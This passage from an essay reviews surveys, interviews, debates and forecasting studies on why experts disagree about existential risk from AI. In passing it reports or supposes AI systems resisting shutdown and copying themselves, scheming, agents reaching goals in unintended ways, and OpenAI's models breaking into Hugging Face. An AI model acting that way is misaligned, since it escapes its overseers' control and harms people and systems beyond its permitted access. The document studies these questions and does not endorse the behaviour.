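Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means familiarity can account for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Among those who knew the concept, 29 percent still expected AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

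Field also tested whether respondents knew the terms rather than whether they understood the ideas. Most respondents barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", but 51 percent agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge, which is close to what the concept predicts.

Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. But a correlation can't show whether familiarity or worry came first. Reading about AI risk may make people worry, but worried people also have more reason to read about it, and people who find the idea silly tend to stop reading early. The seven safety researchers may have gained both their knowledge and their worry from their jobs, and the correlation would probably be weaker without them.

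Field included an experiment that can separate these explanations. Each respondent read one of four texts, chosen at random: an essay on alignment by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future, or a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents then rated the statements again. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

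Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about one point on the five-point scale, or somewhat less because Field could compare each person's answers before and after. It would probably have missed a quarter-point shift in experts' views, which could still be a good result for a short text.

### Ninety-seven conversations

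*Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) draws on interviews that Vael Gates held with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and will have an incentive to avoid being shut off, then discussed the researchers' objections. Five or six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of them, and 82 replied. About half (51 percent) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new in their work.

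That is only weak evidence that explaining the arguments persuades people, because Gates didn't ask which way their beliefs had changed. A researcher who came away with a clearer idea of why the argument fails could truthfully have answered yes. That was also the polite answer, since Gates had spent up to an hour explaining why the subject mattered.

Gates found that researchers who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were slightly more sympathetic to the arguments, much as in Field's survey. Those who accepted both arguments tended to have stronger publication records and to work at higher-ranked universities, so the skeptics weren't simply the people who knew most about AI. But neither sympathy during the interview nor a researcher's forecast of when AGI would arrive predicted whether the interview would have a lasting effect.

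Almost no one worried about AGI unless they believed it would arrive. Explaining instrumental convergence to someone who doubts AGI will ever arrive therefore doesn't address their objection.

The choice of text may matter too. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Collin Burns had about 28 machine learning researchers rate eight introductions to the subject. The researchers gave the highest ratings to "More Is Different for AI", a series of posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and the lowest to Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI. In their comments, they objected to philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence and more material from people in their own field.

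Commenters on LessWrong pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about extinction, so the researchers may have preferred them because they contained the least to disagree with. Gates and Burns asked how much people liked each text, agreed with it and learned from it, but not whether it changed their minds. One commenter wanted to repeat the study with the authors' names swapped, suspecting that readers call an argument "speculative" from a stranger but "insightful" from somebody they respect.

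### Audiences that came to listen

In June 2023, four well-known experts debated before a large audience at the Munk Debates in Toronto. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell opposed it. Support for the motion fell only slightly, from 67 to 64 percent. The skeptics won under the debate's rules because they had gained votes, but a three-point change could easily reflect differences in who voted.

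Nate Soares did better at Harvard in March 2026, though he had no opponent on stage. He spoke for about 13 minutes, answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took questions from the audience. Soares and Kestin reported the results themselves in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, 33 percent raised their estimate of the risk, 7 percent lowered it and 61 percent gave the same answer. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

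The 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments changed their estimates the most. Nine raised them and none lowered them, for an average increase of 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Two people are too few to suggest that expertise makes people more doubtful, but an argument plausibly has most of its effect the first time someone hears it.

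Before the talk, attendees who knew the arguments well were no more worried than those who didn't. This is weak evidence against the idea that familiarity produces concern, but everyone there had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The audience is also the study's main problem, since people who already put the risk at around 50 percent are not skeptics. The study also had no comparison group and no later follow-up to check whether the effect lasted. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to give higher numbers after hearing the talk.

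### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran the most thorough test in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI, as they report in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant subjects. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism.

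For eight weeks the two groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI after GPT-4 came out.

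Ignorance can't explain the gap, because it remained after this much discussion. Members of each group could summarize the other side's arguments well, and the skeptics had worked harder. The project shows that well-informed skeptics exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are among AI researchers, because the organizers had picked people who disagreed strongly.

Skeptics whose estimates barely change may still have weighed the arguments fairly. Suppose some new evidence is ten times as likely to appear if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. By the usual rule for updating probabilities, someone who started at 0.1 percent should move to about 1 percent, and someone who started at 25 percent should move to about 77 percent. Both have updated correctly, but they are now further apart in percentage points. Moving the skeptic from 0.1 to 25 percent would take evidence more than 300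 times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't, which a conversation seldom provides.

The participants searched for events before 2030 that would narrow their disagreement, and found little that would. One of the best candidates was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. They expected the answer to reduce the gap of 22.7 percentage points between them by only about 1.2 points.

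The two groups agreed on much else. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outdo people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge loss of population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics not until 2450. Some of the skeptics disliked that label, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

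### Engineers and philosophers

Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the remaining disagreement to different assumptions about how the world works. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Each group relied on a different precedent, and reading about AI can't show which is the better comparison.

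The concerned participants were also willing to give real weight to arguments with many steps, which the skeptics doubted were much use for predicting anything. A demonstration of dangerous behavior by an AI would move the skeptics more than another argument that such behavior is likely.

Field quotes Steinhardt, whose posts the machine learning researchers liked best, on a similar divide in AI safety work. In the engineering approach, researchers start with current systems and look for problems that are already serious, or that are minor now but likely to get worse. In the philosophy approach, they think about the limit of very advanced systems and consider thought experiments that make no sense for any existing machine. Russell's coffee robot is an example of the philosophy approach. An engineer may understand the example perfectly and still ask which real system behaves that way.

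In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used AI models to break down statements about AI from Lex Fridman's podcast. They compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and looked for the claims at the root of each conflict. About 40 percent of these claims concerned cause and effect, 26 percent were forecasts, 19 percent concerned present facts and 11 percent concerned values.

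LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agree about the current state of the technology, and both consider extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and people to develop countermeasures, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy replies that nobody gets a second chance after an extinction. Koçak and colleagues sum up the wider debate as "design versus emergence", meaning a disagreement over whether AI's makers can anticipate its behavior or whether it develops beyond what they can foresee. This division resembles Field's tool and agent clusters, although the podcast's guests are not typical AI researchers, and AI models did most of the sorting.

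Engineers who wait for evidence from real systems could miss a danger that appears only in a system too powerful to correct. Philosophers can make a mistake that no experiment catches, as happened with the simple counting argument for scheming. But people had worried in theory about machines reaching goals in unintended ways before OpenAI saw its agents do it.

Some people in AI safety think the field has relied too much on theory. *Big Picture AI Safety* interviewed 17 of the field's experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what mistakes the movement had made. Overly theoretical argument was among the most common answers, along with insularity and putting people off with weird or extreme views. Nobody from MIRI, the group most associated with theoretical argument, was available for an interview, so the answers don't include MIRI's defense of that approach.

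### What events can do

A better forecasting record would be a reason to trust one side over the other. In an earlier project, in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and experts predict risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. By mid-2025 it could check 38 of their short-term questions, and its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Equal accuracy on events a few years away doesn't show who is right about 2100, but it gives neither side a reason to defer to the other.

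Opinions have moved as AI has improved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts from summer 2025 with those the same people made in April and May 2026. Participants rated how much AI would affect society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where 8 is a technology as important as electricity. Over nine months the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' rose less, from 7.86 to 8.06, while the general public's barely changed. The scale measures impact rather than danger, so a high rating could also reflect benefits such as a cure for cancer.

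Still, expectations about progress affect estimates of danger. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gave AI a 2 percent chance of causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if progress is slow, and a 10 percent chance if it is rapid. So someone who comes to expect rapid progress may raise their estimate of the risk without hearing any new argument about an AI's goals. The superforecasters also considered a smaller disaster likely, giving a 70 percent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, compared with the experts' 62 percent.

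The 2023 skeptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behavior would change their minds more than theory would. The institute finished collecting these forecasts on June 10, 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.
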